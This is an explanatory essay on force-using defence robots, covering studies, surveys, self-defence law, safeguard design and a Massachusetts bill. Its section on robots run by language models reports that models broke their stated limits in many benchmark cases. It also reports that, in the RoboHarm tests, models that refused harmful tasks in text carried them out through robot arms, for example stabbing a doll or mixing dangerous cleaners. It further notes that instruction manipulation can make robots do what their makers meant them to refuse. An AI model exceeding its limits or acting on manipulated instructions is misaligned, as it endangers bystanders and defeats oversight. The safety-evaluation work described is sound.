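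The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that having any robot reduces the number of victims. Across all four versions, the reduction was 25.5 percent, with a p-value of 0.008. But McClurg had registered 45 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many produces some false positives. After he corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result for the most disruptive robot stayed well below the cut-off after the same correction.

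Most of the reduction in victims seems to have come from the smoke. Adding smoke to the siren and lights cut victims by 36 percent. Adding the siren and lights to a bare robot cut them by only 9 percent, a drop small enough to be chance. Volunteers also looked at the robot less once it gave off smoke (10.1 percent of the time, down from 12.9), so the smoke probably saved people by hiding them rather than by drawing the shooter's attention. McClurg didn't test smoke without a robot, so a school can't tell from his results whether smoke machines on the ceiling would work as well.

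McClurg also recorded how far each volunteer walked but reports no result for it, so it is unclear whether the robots slowed the shooter down, which was the original idea, or only made it harder for him to aim. He describes the control group as coming from an earlier study. If those 30 men played under slightly different conditions, part of the 47 percent might not be due to the robots. This would not affect the comparisons between one robot and another.

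Students playing shooters in headsets may not behave like real attackers. McClurg responds by citing an earlier study in which volunteers playing shooters matched real ones on shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. He adds that police reports describe most school shooters as calm and unhurried. This makes it plausible that role-play captures how an attacker moves through a school with no robot in it. It is much weaker evidence of how he would react to a robot, because there are no real cases to compare. A real attacker might panic, shoot the robot first, or read about it beforehand and plan around it, whereas a volunteer knows that the robot can't hurt him and that the game ends after five minutes.

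The simulated robot was also more capable than a real one would be. It never lost track of the shooter, and it moved at 130 percent of his walking speed. The commercial robot it copies has a top speed of 1.7 metres a second, slightly faster than an average walk, so a shooter who ran would outpace it. McClurg did not measure whether smoke slows students who are trying to escape, and smoke could also keep police from seeing who has the gun. Interpreted cautiously, the 47 percent figure suggests that smoke released close to a shooter can disrupt his attack under favourable conditions. It provides little evidence about Campus Guardian Angel's drones, which fly, ram and spray gel.

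### Which robot defenders people accept

Public anger can end a robot programme before anyone knows whether the robot works, as San Francisco's police found in 2022. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) studied what people would accept from a robot defending someone else. They call this "robot self-defense" and limit it to immediate physical threats when safe retreat isn't possible. They consider care robots, cleaning robots and self-driving cars that happen to be near an attack, rather than machines built as guards.

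Cooney and colleagues began with a literature review, taking the first 50 search results from each of three databases. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, 44 remained, none directly on their topic. They found several reasons for caution in related research. In one experiment, people found it less acceptable for a robot to fight back than for a human. Victims of domestic violence may refuse a robot's help because they fear later reprisals. Cooney and colleagues also point to a rise in violent crime after American states passed "stand your ground" laws, which let people use force without first trying to retreat. They worry that people who count on a robot might likewise be slower to run away.

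In the survey, 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States watched eight animated clips in random order. In each eight-second clip, an attacker targets a human victim and a defender stops him. Respondents then rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Attacker | Defender | Defender's response | More accepting country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, pushing | Human | Push | United States |
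| Human, pushing | Humanoid robot | Push | United States |
| Human, pushing | Self-driving car | Push | United States |
| Humanoid robot, pushing | Human | Push | No clear difference |
| Humanoid robot, pushing | Humanoid robot | Push | No clear difference |
| Human with a gun | Humanoid robot | Shoot | United States |
| Human with a gun | Humanoid robot | Push | Japan |
| Human with a gun | Humanoid robot | Disarm | Japan |

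Respondents in both countries were most favourable to the humanoid that disarmed a gunman or pushed him away, and least favourable to the car and to the humanoid that shot him. Only the car in Japan had an average rating below the neutral midpoint. Japanese respondents preferred a human defender to a humanoid one, and they accepted force against a robot attacker more readily than the same force against a human. Neither difference was clear among American respondents.

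The choice of clip accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in ratings, with other factors set aside, while country alone accounted for less than 1 percent. Americans were therefore not much keener on robot defenders overall. The countries did differ over particular kinds of defence, and Americans were more willing to accept a robot that shoots.

The ratings roughly match the law on the use of force. Japanese respondents accepted a robot's push more readily against a gunman than against someone who was only pushing, which fits proportionality. In both countries people preferred pushing a gunman to shooting him, which fits necessity. But the clips made necessity easy to judge, because the push always worked. A real robot that pushes an armed man may get the victim killed, and Cooney and colleagues left failed attempts to defend someone for later research.

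The comparison between countries is also unreliable. Men made up 69 percent of the people recruited in the United States and 48 percent of those in Japan, and men tend to view firearms and the use of force more favourably than women do. Cooney and colleagues also excluded anyone who left answers blank or gave every clip the same rating, which removed 19 percent of the Americans but under 2 percent of the Japanese. Many of those Americans were probably answering carelessly to get paid, but the rule would also have excluded anyone who really found all eight defences equally acceptable.

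### Robots meant to protect women

The clips leave out the hard part, which is identifying the attacker. *Designing Robots to Help Women* (Cooney, Klasén and Alonso-Fernandez, 2024), an exploratory paper from Sweden, raises this problem. The three researchers, one of whom works for the Swedish police, collected ideas for robots that could help with crime, health and daily life. For example, a woman crossing a car park at night might summon a drone from a nearby rooftop. It would buzz loudly and fly erratically at head height, and a man who came too close might get hurt. Other drones would pepper-spray an attacker from behind, dazzle him with a laser or mark him with paint.

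These are only ideas, and the one prototype, a system for finding hidden cameras, used no force. It found four of five cameras among 22 household objects. The thermal camera was too heavy for the drone, so the researchers tested it on a desk.

Their warnings are more useful. Telling victim from perpetrator is "highly challenging" when several people are present, and a criminal could wear a disguise to make a robot misidentify an innocent man as the perpetrator. A hacker could make a robot that guards a woman's personal space slip a sedative into her drink. Even if nobody misuses it, a drone could reveal where she is hiding, or crash and block her way out.

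The researchers suggest that women could set up their own protective robots. That would help against strangers, but a violent partner may know the password or have bought the robot himself. A home robot would need a way for the victim to lock him out, and he would probably notice if she used it.

### When a person may use force against a robot

If a disguise or a software error causes a robot to attack the wrong person, that person may be entitled to fight it off. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) explains when American law would allow this and argues that engineers should plan a robot's movements accordingly. It covers ground robots in public places, such as delivery robots on pavements.

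To claim self-defence against a robot, a person must reasonably believe, even if mistakenly, that physical harm is imminent, and must respond in proportion to the threat. He can't smash a robot because it knocked him over yesterday, and American courts have not accepted that an invasion of privacy justifies self-defence. Proportionality is easier to satisfy against a robot than against a human, because the robot is property with no right to preserve itself. Destroying a robot that shoves someone may therefore be lawful, even though killing a person over a shove is a serious crime.

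Zhu and colleagues describe three robots that follow accepted rules of navigation and still frighten people:

- A robot trails someone walking home at night, quietly and at a constant distance, then speeds up to pass.
- A robot tracks the gaze of a person at a bus stop so that it can stay in plain view. He is trying to read the bus numbers, and it seems to be blocking him on purpose.
- A legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and goes into a safe mode, which means sitting down on the ground.

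They conclude that force against the robot would be justified in all three cases. That is plausible in the first case, at the moment something accelerates from behind in the dark. It is doubtful in the third, because a robot that has sat down is no longer approaching anyone, and being startled isn't the same as believing harm is imminent. None of the court cases they cite involves a robot. They also argue that courts may be more lenient about what counts as a reasonable fear because robots are unfamiliar, but this argument will weaken as people get used to robots.

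Zhu and colleagues' practical advice is more convincing. They want companies to announce that a person's safety always comes before the robot's survival, and they want technical standards to cover bystanders who know nothing about robots. They also call for research on which robot movements people understand, and on how attitudes differ between groups, since police robots have often patrolled poor Black neighbourhoods. They put more hope in legibility than in making robots explain their decisions, the aim of much research, because someone who passes a robot on the pavement has no time for an explanation. A robot is legible if people can tell what it is about to do by watching it, as they can with a car's turn signal.

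The robots in these examples carry no weapons. People have more reason to fear a robot with a pepper-spray nozzle, so the advice matters even more for robots that can use force. Such a robot should approach from the front, where the person can see it, and make enough noise that it doesn't seem to be following them secretly. Engineers can't simply copy how a polite human guard behaves, because in one experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people trusted a human more when he approached slowly but a robot more when it approached quickly. Before using force, the robot should use both sound and light to make clear who operates it and what the person has to do, because some people are deaf, some are blind and some don't speak the language.

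Withdrawal is harder to get right. In *Rowe v. United States* (1896), Rowe kicked a man and then stepped back, and the man attacked him with a knife. The Supreme Court held that stepping back had revived Rowe's right to defend himself, because people understand it as leaving the fight. Robots have no gesture that people understand as clearly as that. Backing away with the nozzle pointed at the ground is probably the clearest option, but researchers should test it on people who have never seen the robot.

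This also means that a robot should normally not use force to defend itself. If a frightened man beats it with an umbrella, he can damage only property, and spraying him would protect nobody. The exception is when an attacker is smashing the robot to reach the person behind it.

This advice conflicts with the virtual-reality results. The robot that saved the most people raced at the shooter, got in front of him and blinded him. A gunman has no right to defend himself against lawful force, but an innocent person would almost certainly take that behaviour for an attack. An aggressive approach therefore makes sense only against someone who is visibly attacking people, and a robot still looking for the attacker should behave like the cautious robot.

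### Obedience to security robots

A robot whose orders people follow will need force less often. In a laboratory experiment at SWPS University in Poland, 63 percent of participants obeyed a humanoid robot in a position of authority, compared with 75 percent who obeyed a human. Those supervised by the robot also worked more slowly and less effectively. Rea, Lee and colleagues (2025) warn in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* that people easily ignore a robot that doesn't convey authority.

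The source of a robot's authority is less clear. In one of the earlier experiments that McClurg reviews, people complied more with a robot guard when they saw it as human-like, but in several others a human-like design made no difference. People complied more with coercive language than with offers of reward, but were less willing to comply when a robot punished them. A robot may therefore get better results by threatening punishment than by carrying it out. In *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot*, Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues tested their robot at a real public event. They modelled its behaviour on human guards because people don't readily accept being told off by a machine. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) examines whether people trust a security robot more if it can give rewards.

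Most of these experiments involve low stakes. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), a robot rolls up to people who have just finished a computer task and asks them to fill in a questionnaire. The study measures compliance by how many of the 300 questions they agree to answer. A person who agrees to answer a robot's questions may still refuse to put down a knife when it tells him to, especially if he is drunk or has just stabbed someone.

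Too much obedience to a robot is also dangerous. In their 2023 review, Cooney and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which participants followed a robot's directions even though they had seen it malfunction. If a defence robot misidentifies the attacker, bystanders might help it hold down the wrong person.

### What approval can establish

Many of the robots in recent surveys of attitudes to police and military robots use no force, so the results may not apply to robots that do. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,194 Chinese police officers, who preferred a "crime-fighting" humanoid to a "service" one. The crime-fighting robot's jobs were surveillance, intelligence gathering, predicting crime and investigating it, and an officer who wants help with those may not want a robot that restrains people.

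*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) separates force from automation more carefully. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with different amounts of human control. The questions were about armies, so the answers are only a rough guide to what people would accept from a security robot or a care robot.

The choice of scenario can also raise approval. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that American experiments often describe the targets as terrorists, which may inflate support. The animated clips in the Japanese and American survey have a similar weakness, because the attacker is obvious and the robot always picks the right person.

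Acceptance surveys measure people's judgements, which elected officials have good reason to want to know. But a large majority can approve of an unnecessary shooting, since necessity depends on what else would have stopped the attacker. Approval is also no evidence that a robot works, because the respondents who watched the clips were rating animations in which the robot succeeded. Researchers would learn more by including failures. For example, they could ask parents whether they would want a robot in their child's school if it sprayed one bystander for every ten attackers it stopped.

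## Programming a robot to decide when force is allowed

A real robot has to work out from its sensors who the attacker is and then apply some rule about force. The best-known rule, the First Law in Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story *Runaround*, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm.

The two halves of the law conflict when one person attacks another. If a man is stabbing a woman and a robot can stop him only by breaking his wrist, the robot violates the first half if it acts and the second half if it does nothing. One solution is to rank the two halves, as the "do no harm" principle proposed for care robots does, but under that principle the robot would not intervene. Another is to let the robot do whatever leaves the fewest people hurt, but then it could throw a bystander into the attacker's path. The legal rules on defence of others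 avoid both results because they allow force, but only against the attacker and only when the threat is imminent and the force is necessary and proportionate. These rules remove the contradiction, but the robot then needs some way to tell whether a threat is imminent and whether force is necessary.

For a long time nobody could test the First Law on a machine. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, recall that roboticists in 2009 dismissed the idea of programming the laws into robots because they had no way to turn English into code. Language models removed this obstacle, because a developer can add an English rule to the instructions a model receives.

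Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, did this with the First Law. They showed three models pictures of a person and asked how hard a robot arm should push, twist or grip. No robot touched anyone. Some requests were violent, such as breaking a wrist or strangling a neck, and others were helpful, such as setting a dislocated wrist or massaging a neck. The table gives the share of requests for which the models planned a forceful movement.

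| Type of movement | Request | Without the First Law | With the First Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing and twisting | Violent | 53% | 19% |
| Pushing and twisting | Helpful | 50% | 38% |
| Gripping | Violent | 67% | 1.7% |
| Gripping | Helpful | 91% | 45% |

The law stopped models from planning many violent actions, but also many helpful ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, planned 73 percent of the helpful grips without the law and none with it. A rule that only forbids injury does little to help a model distinguish a massage from a strangling. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because these models date from early 2025 and Xie and colleagues counted a plan as forceful whether or not it would have worked.

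### Rules and the reasonable-person test

In *Ethics and Security Automata*, Welsh argues that programmers can write down the missing rules. He proposes testing the resulting machine against the "reasonable person", the imaginary sensible adult courts use as a standard. If the machine decides as that person would, it has shown a measurable degree of moral competence. Welsh applies this approach to police and military robots, and to civilian robots with everyday security jobs such as childcare.

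Suppose a childcare robot is minding a five-year-old boy and his baby sister, and the boy lifts a wooden block over her head. Its programmers might have given it rules like these:

1. If a child is about to hurt someone seriously and a word won't stop him in time, block the blow or hold his arm.
2. If there is time, tell him to stop and call a parent.
3. Let go as soon as the danger is over.
4. Never use force to punish a child or make him obey.

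The robot first has to turn its camera images into facts that the rules can use, such as "heavy object", "raised" and "baby within reach". Then it looks for a rule that fits them. To test the robot, its makers could stage several hundred scenes and ask a panel of adults what a sensible babysitter would do in each. In some scenes the block would be foam, or the boy would be handing it to his sister. The robot would pass if it agreed with the panel about as often as the members agreed with one another.

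Welsh also wants machines to follow the spirit of a rule, not just its letter. If the first rule covered only raised objects, a robot that followed it literally would let the boy push his sister's pram down the stairs.

A robot doesn't need a complete theory of morality to decide when force is allowed. MacIntosh (2017), who wants to automate the making and enforcement of law as far as possible, argues that law and morality are structured similarly to automata. Elsewhere, MacIntosh points out that police officers, judges and legislators are each responsible for only part of the law, so a robot also needs to master only its own role. For example, a childcare robot needs rules about hitting but not about trespass.

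A robot could pass every test and still misjudge people in use. If it makes no mistakes in 1,000 independent test cases, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A patrol robot that judges 1,000 people a day could still misjudge up to about three of them a day on average. That limit holds only if the people it meets resemble the test cases.

Welsh's approach has a military predecessor in the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed for armed robots in the late 2000s. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast. He designed it partly because robots might behave better than soldiers, since they would not feel vengeance or fatigue. Lin lists both among the human failings in combat in *Robots in War*.

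The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It checks each proposal against rules that Arkin drew from the law of war and the mission's orders. The weapon stays locked unless at least one rule requires the attack and no rule forbids it. The governor then estimates the damage to civilians and looks for a weapon and aiming point that keep the damage within a limit. If it finds none, the weapon stays locked. In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because they are standing in a cemetery.

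A civilian robot could also be required to have a positive reason for force and no objection to it, but the reasons would have to be different. In war, killing enemy fighters can be an objective in itself, but as Asaro points out, killing a suspect is never an objective of law enforcement. The governor also relied on good information. It could avoid attacking the cemetery because someone had marked it on a map, but a patrol robot would have to judge people's intentions, which nobody can mark for it in the same way.

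### Asaro's deadly design problem

Robot designers normally try to prevent injuries. Once they give a robot the means to use force, they have to decide when it should injure someone. Asaro calls this the "deadly design problem" and doubts that sensors and rules can solve it.

Asaro's example starts with raised hands, the gesture in the protest slogan "Hands up, don't shoot!" An engineer could probably train software to recognise the gesture, but the robot would also have to interpret it. A person with raised hands may be surrendering, shielding their face or signing that they are deaf. Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot for ignoring spoken orders while he was trying to tell them he couldn't hear.

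The engineer also has to choose whose interpretation of a gesture to build in. At the trial of the Los Angeles officers who beat Rodney King, defence experts went through the video frame by frame and interpreted a movement of King's ankle, as he lay on the ground being beaten, as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. Software trained on those experts' labels would classify almost anything as a threat. Asaro leans towards using the public's interpretation, because people can avoid seeming dangerous only if they know what counts as a threat.

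Weapons are similarly hard to identify. Police have shot people who were holding toy guns, and almost any object can serve as a weapon. A robot in a hospital shouldn't treat every patient with a walking stick as armed, but it should notice when someone is beating another person with one. To distinguish these cases, it has to infer what the person holding the stick intends.

Imminence depends on more than a spoken threat. A man who shouts that he'll kill his neighbour may have no means of doing it, and someone may still be able to talk him out of it. Necessity is even harder to judge, because the robot has to consider everything else that might work. Asaro argues that a machine that can predict where a blow will land can often block it, grab the weapon or move the victim out of the way, so it needs to hurt people less often as its predictions improve.

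Asaro thinks machines may become good at predicting physical events, but that their ability to predict people is more fundamentally limited because people react to predictions. A robot that predicts a fight and moves in on a nervous man may start that fight. A robot must also stop when a suspect gives up, and Asaro accepts that some people will fool it by pretending to. This does little harm when only the robot is at risk, but it could get a hostage killed.

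He concludes that a human must decide whether to use force and be accountable for that decision. He also suggests that roboticists consider a code of ethics that rules out violent force by robots. *No justice no robots* (2023) goes further and rejects any collaboration between roboticists and the police.

Welsh and Asaro disagree mostly about whether a robot can recognise the situations its rules cover. The childcare rules are easy to follow once someone has established that the boy is about to hit his sister, but Asaro doubts that a machine can establish this. His doubts are strongest for threats, which require predicting what a person will do, and weaker for an attack in progress, because a man firing into a crowd has already shown what he intends. Asaro also measures robots against good human judgement, while admitting that nobody knows how often officers judge threats correctly. He was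 writing in 2016, before language models could describe a street scene from a photograph. That ability has probably made the problem smaller without solving it.

### A design with several layers

Engineers who aren't sure which of the two is right can avoid relying on the robot's judgement alone. One example is the patrol robot with a pepper-spray nozzle that goes to help two cleaners hiding from an intruder. Its designers could limit it in five ways, each guarding against a different failure.

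| Layer | On the patrol robot | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the hardware | A canister with three short bursts, and motors too weak to exceed walking pace | Faulty software and bad commands, whoever sends them |
| Short list of permitted actions | Speak, shine a light, follow, block a door, or spray once from at least two metres | A harmful plan that nobody foresaw, such as tipping a shelf onto the intruder |
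| Human authorisation | A guard approves each burst | A wrong target, or an intruder who has given up |
| Safe default | If the link fails or the guard doesn't answer, the valve stays shut and the robot calls the police | Force without a human decision |
| Record for review | Video, sensor data and approvals, stored where the guard can't delete them | Abuse and repeated mistakes that got past everything else |

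The hardware cap is the most dependable layer because it needs no judgement. A canister that holds three bursts can't release a fourth, even if a hacker controls the robot. But the cap doesn't stop the robot from spraying a member of the cleaning staff three times.

A program separate from the AI model that makes the plans should enforce the list of permitted actions, and it should be small enough for engineers to check in full. It could stop the robot from coming closer than its minimum distance by using a control barrier function like those that limit the speed of factory arms. The list should also vary from place to place, since spray in a stairwell may make someone fall. According to *ARC* (2026), today's safety tests examine an AI model's behaviour but don't settle what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

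The guard's approval should cover a single burst and expire after a few seconds. Otherwise the intruder may have dropped his knife by the time the robot fires.

Engineers have to choose the robot's default action carefully, because stopping isn't always safe, for example when a robot is partway through lifting the care-home patient. If the patrol robot loses its link while blocking the door between the intruder and the cleaners, it should probably stay there. A record of the incident comes too late to protect someone the robot has wrongly sprayed, but Axon's third law calls for one after every use of force, and without these records nobody could tell how often the other safeguards fail.

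Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares a similar set of safeguards against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If the detector and the guard each miss one error in 100, together they miss one in 10,000, provided their misses are unrelated. They can be related, however, because a dark corridor can mislead both the detector and a guard watching the same camera.

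### False alarms and human approval

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly flag innocent people. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 patrol robots, each passing 1,000 people a day, would have a billion encounters in 1,000 days. Suppose that one encounter in ten million involves an attacker, that the detector detects 99 percent of attackers, and that it raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 other encounters. A guard then reviews each alarm, rejecting 99 percent of the false ones and approving 95 percent of the true ones.

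| Stage | Attackers | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Alarms from the detector | 99 | about 10,000 |
| Uses of force the guard approves | 94 | about 100 |

The probability that an alarm is true is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

and after the guard's check it rises to

94 / (94 + 100) ≈ 48%

So even with a detector and a guard who both sound very reliable, the robots would spray slightly more innocent people than attackers and fail to stop six attackers out of 100. A 1 percent success rate might be tolerable if the robot responded to an alarm only by asking whether everything was all right, but it clearly isn't tolerable for pepper spray.

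Even the 48 percent holds only if the guard's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is unlikely. An umbrella that the detector misclassifies as a rifle may also look like one to the guard, especially with a red box drawn around it. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations, which psychologists call automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether automated aids bias people's decisions in a 1999 flight-simulation experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Participants who watched the instruments without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of certain events. Participants whose aid failed to flag those events responded correctly to only 59 percent. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, found that professionals are also susceptible. In that study, 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing ratings that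 supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

Neither experiment involved force, and a guard may hesitate longer before letting a robot spray a stranger than a radiologist does before giving a rating. But if the guards in the example rejected only half of the false alarms, they would approve force against about 5,000 innocent people, and fewer than 2 percent of approved uses would be against attackers.

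Better procedures could reduce the bias. The guard could watch the plain video and say what he sees before the software's label appears. The control room could also insert staged alarms, as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images, and measure how many each guard rejects, to identify guards who approve nearly everything and so provide no check.

Turning the detector on only when there is other evidence of an attack would help far more. Suppose that it runs only after a true report of gunfire, and that one in 100 people the robot then meets is the attacker. Because frightened people run and police officers carry guns, assume that false alarms become 100 times as common, or one in 1,000. In 10,000 encounters the detector would raise 99 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so 91 percent of alarms would be true before anyone checked them. This is a strong argument against robots that patrol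 in search of attackers, but a weaker one for robots that respond to alerts, because many alerts are false.

### Robots run by language models

Language models increasingly plan robots' actions. Typically, one model processes images of the scene and selects the next step, and a second model turns that step into movements. This makes it easy to give the robot written rules. Much of the published work on such rules comes from Google DeepMind.

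Sermanet and colleagues use the term "robot constitution" for a set of rules written in ordinary language. The rules go at the start of the model's instructions, before any task. They had AI models write the rules from examples. A model looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and suggests a change that would make it dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator makes the change. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with a rule that would prevent the bad ones. Software then searches for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer and amends the rule.

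To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of scenes and instructions. The model classifies each instruction as undesirable or not, and its score is how often it agrees with human judges. In one scene, a recycling robot is told to ignore a child who is watching it and crush the rubbish. The answer depends heavily on context, since a demolition robot may pick up a chainsaw to cut a table leg but a robot butler shouldn't. The best constitution reached 84.3 percent agreement and outperformed rules written by people. Amendments raised another constitution's agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. Even with the best constitution, the model disagreed with people about one time in six, which is far too often for decisions about force.

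ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), followed in September 2025. Its scenes are based on reports from American emergency departments and on safety rules for industrial robots. The benchmark concerns accidents, but several of its tasks resemble legal questions about the use of force.

| Task | Result | Nearest question about force |
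|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury from a written description | 92.3% correct, on average, for three leading models | How serious is the threat? |
| Judge how an action would change the danger | 74% correct for the best model | Would this act help? |
| Find the last moment in a video when a robot could prevent the injury | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Is the harm imminent? |
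| Keep to the robot's stated limits when looking at a picture | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases | Does the act stay within the cap? |

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were much worse at recognising dangers in video than in written descriptions of a scene. This fits Asaro's view that the hard part is interpreting the situation before applying any rules. A model may also exceed the limits in its instructions, which supports a hardware cap.

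Those were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones do better. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, report that the model perceives the risk of injury better than the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash, by 6 percent in text and 10 percent in video. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released a successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say it is better than the older version and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It stops a humanoid when someone comes close and lets it resume work once the area is clear.

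Parada (2026) also announced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a planning model refuses tasks that exceed the robot's limits, stops the robot after a fault or when people are too close, holds back tasks the robot probably can't do, and asks a human for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

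A security robot could use the ability to ask for help, since this comes close to seeking human authorisation. The protective stop is right for a household robot, but it would make a robot defender freeze as soon as it reached the attacker. The terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) rule out such work anyway, because they bar using the model wherever a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. The company also says that an earlier version's person detection isn't a guaranteed safety-rated system.

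Most of these tests score answers to questions. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that researchers need to test what happens when a model controls a physical machine. Sun, Leet and colleagues did this in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), using a benchmark called RoboHarm. They gave seven recent models the same five harmful tasks, first in text and then through a two-armed robot, either real or simulated. One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" on a table that held bread and a baby doll. Others included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and putting a screwdriver in a toaster.

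The models refused 73 percent of the requests in text. When six of them then controlled the real robot by choosing positions for its grippers, they refused only 18 percent of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but no trials on the real robot. Three models that directly controlled the robot's joints refused 41 percent of trials.

Part of the gap comes from poor vision. Two models described the doll as something like a white bag. But when Sun and colleagues also gave the models a list of the objects in simulation, the models still refused only 18 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix and still nearly always tried to pour them together. The rates are limited as evidence because each task had only one wording and stabbing a doll does not hurt anyone.

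Of 214 refusals on safety grounds, only 12 came after the robot had started the task. The models seem to check for danger once at the beginning and rarely again. But force can stop being justified within a second, if an attacker drops his knife or a child runs in between. A robot that checks only once would keep spraying a man who had surrendered. A separate program should therefore require a new check, and preferably new approval, before each burst.

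People can also manipulate the instructions a language model receives to make a robot do things its makers meant it to refuse. The models are quickly getting better at physical tasks, which increases the damage they do when they ignore a hazard. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that performance on six tasks with robot arms doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026.

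### A test for justified force

None of these benchmarks has a category for justified force. The original ASIMOV benchmark includes dilemmas, some from science fiction, and a few may involve one person attacking another, but it doesn't score those separately. RoboHarm contains only tasks that a robot should refuse, so a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues come closest, because they count a refusal to help as a failure. But in all their helpful tasks, the robot touches a person to care for them, whereas a robot defending someone has to hurt one person to protect another.

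Researchers could test a robot's decisions about force with pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. In one pair, a man raises a hammer over a woman in the first scene and knocks a nail into the wall behind her in the second. In another, two people struggle over a gun, and one of them is a plain-clothes officer in only one of the scenes. In a third, an attacker either continues or puts his hands up halfway through. Other pairs could change only a person's skin colour or clothes, to check whether the robot's decision changes too. The test should count unjustified force and failures to protect someone as separate errors, because a single average could give the same score to a robot that uses force too readily and one that never acts.

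A good test of justified force could show that a robot isn't ready to use it. The test would also help companies build robots that use force, which is a reason to hesitate, but companies are already building them. Police academies train officers with filmed scenarios that require them to decide whether to shoot. Researchers could start by showing the same films to officers and to models, which would also measure the human error rate that Asaro found missing.

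## Laws and pledges against weaponised robots

Some lawmakers want to keep weapons off robots altogether rather than trust software or a guard watching a screen to decide when a robot may use them. According to the law firm Mintz, writing on Mondaq, the most advanced attempt by any American state is Massachusetts bill H.5444, which its supporters call the Responsible Robotics Act. The bill would apply to nearly everyone in the state and cover pepper spray as well as explosives, whereas San Francisco's ban restricts only police use of robots for deadly force.

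### What the Massachusetts bill prohibits

The text is the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). It defines a robotic device as one that can move or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor, either on command or in response to sensors. A weapon is any device "designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury to a person", such as a gun, an irritant, a projectile, a laser or an explosive. The bill creates three offences:

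- knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot that carries a weapon
- knowingly using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime or criminally harass someone
- knowingly using any robot to physically restrain a person, or trying to

Under the Massachusetts bill, a first weapons offence carries 18 months to five years' imprisonment, with no parole before 18 months. A fourth offence carries 10 to 15 years. These terms match the state's penalties for carrying a gun without a licence. For threats, harassment and restraint, a first offence carries a maximum of two and a half years and a $1,000 fine, with no minimum. Wessling (2023), in *Massachusetts legislature to consider bill banning armed robots*, describes an earlier, much milder version that punished violations with fines of $5,000 to $25,000.

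Prison makes sense for someone who mounts a rifle on a robot dog, but the minimum prison sentence is hard to defend for milder weapons. An adult in Massachusetts may carry pepper spray without a licence, yet a student who taped the same canister to a toy drone would face at least 18 months. A man who used an unarmed drone to terrorise his former wife might receive only a fine.

Victims could also sue for damages or ask a court to stop the violation, and a defendant who lost would pay the plaintiff's legal fees. This could matter most in cases against the police, because victims could sue without a prosecutor or grand jury. A Dallas grand jury, for example, declined to charge the officers who used a robot to kill a gunman. Lawsuits against the police may still fail, because American police often have immunity and the bill doesn't remove it.

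The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence companies working under military contracts. The state's attorney general could grant waivers for other work by defence companies, for research on preventing people from arming robots, and for education or entertainment.

Police get a narrower exception. They could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to train for such work. In those emergencies, the text allows police to destroy only property, although Mintz's description of the exception as covering emergencies with imminent threats could suggest that they may also use a robot against an attacker.

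Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter. They would also have to report each use every quarter, including its time, target and reason, and the state would publish the reports once a year. The required details don't include whether the robot injured anyone.

### A large majority in the House and no vote in the Senate

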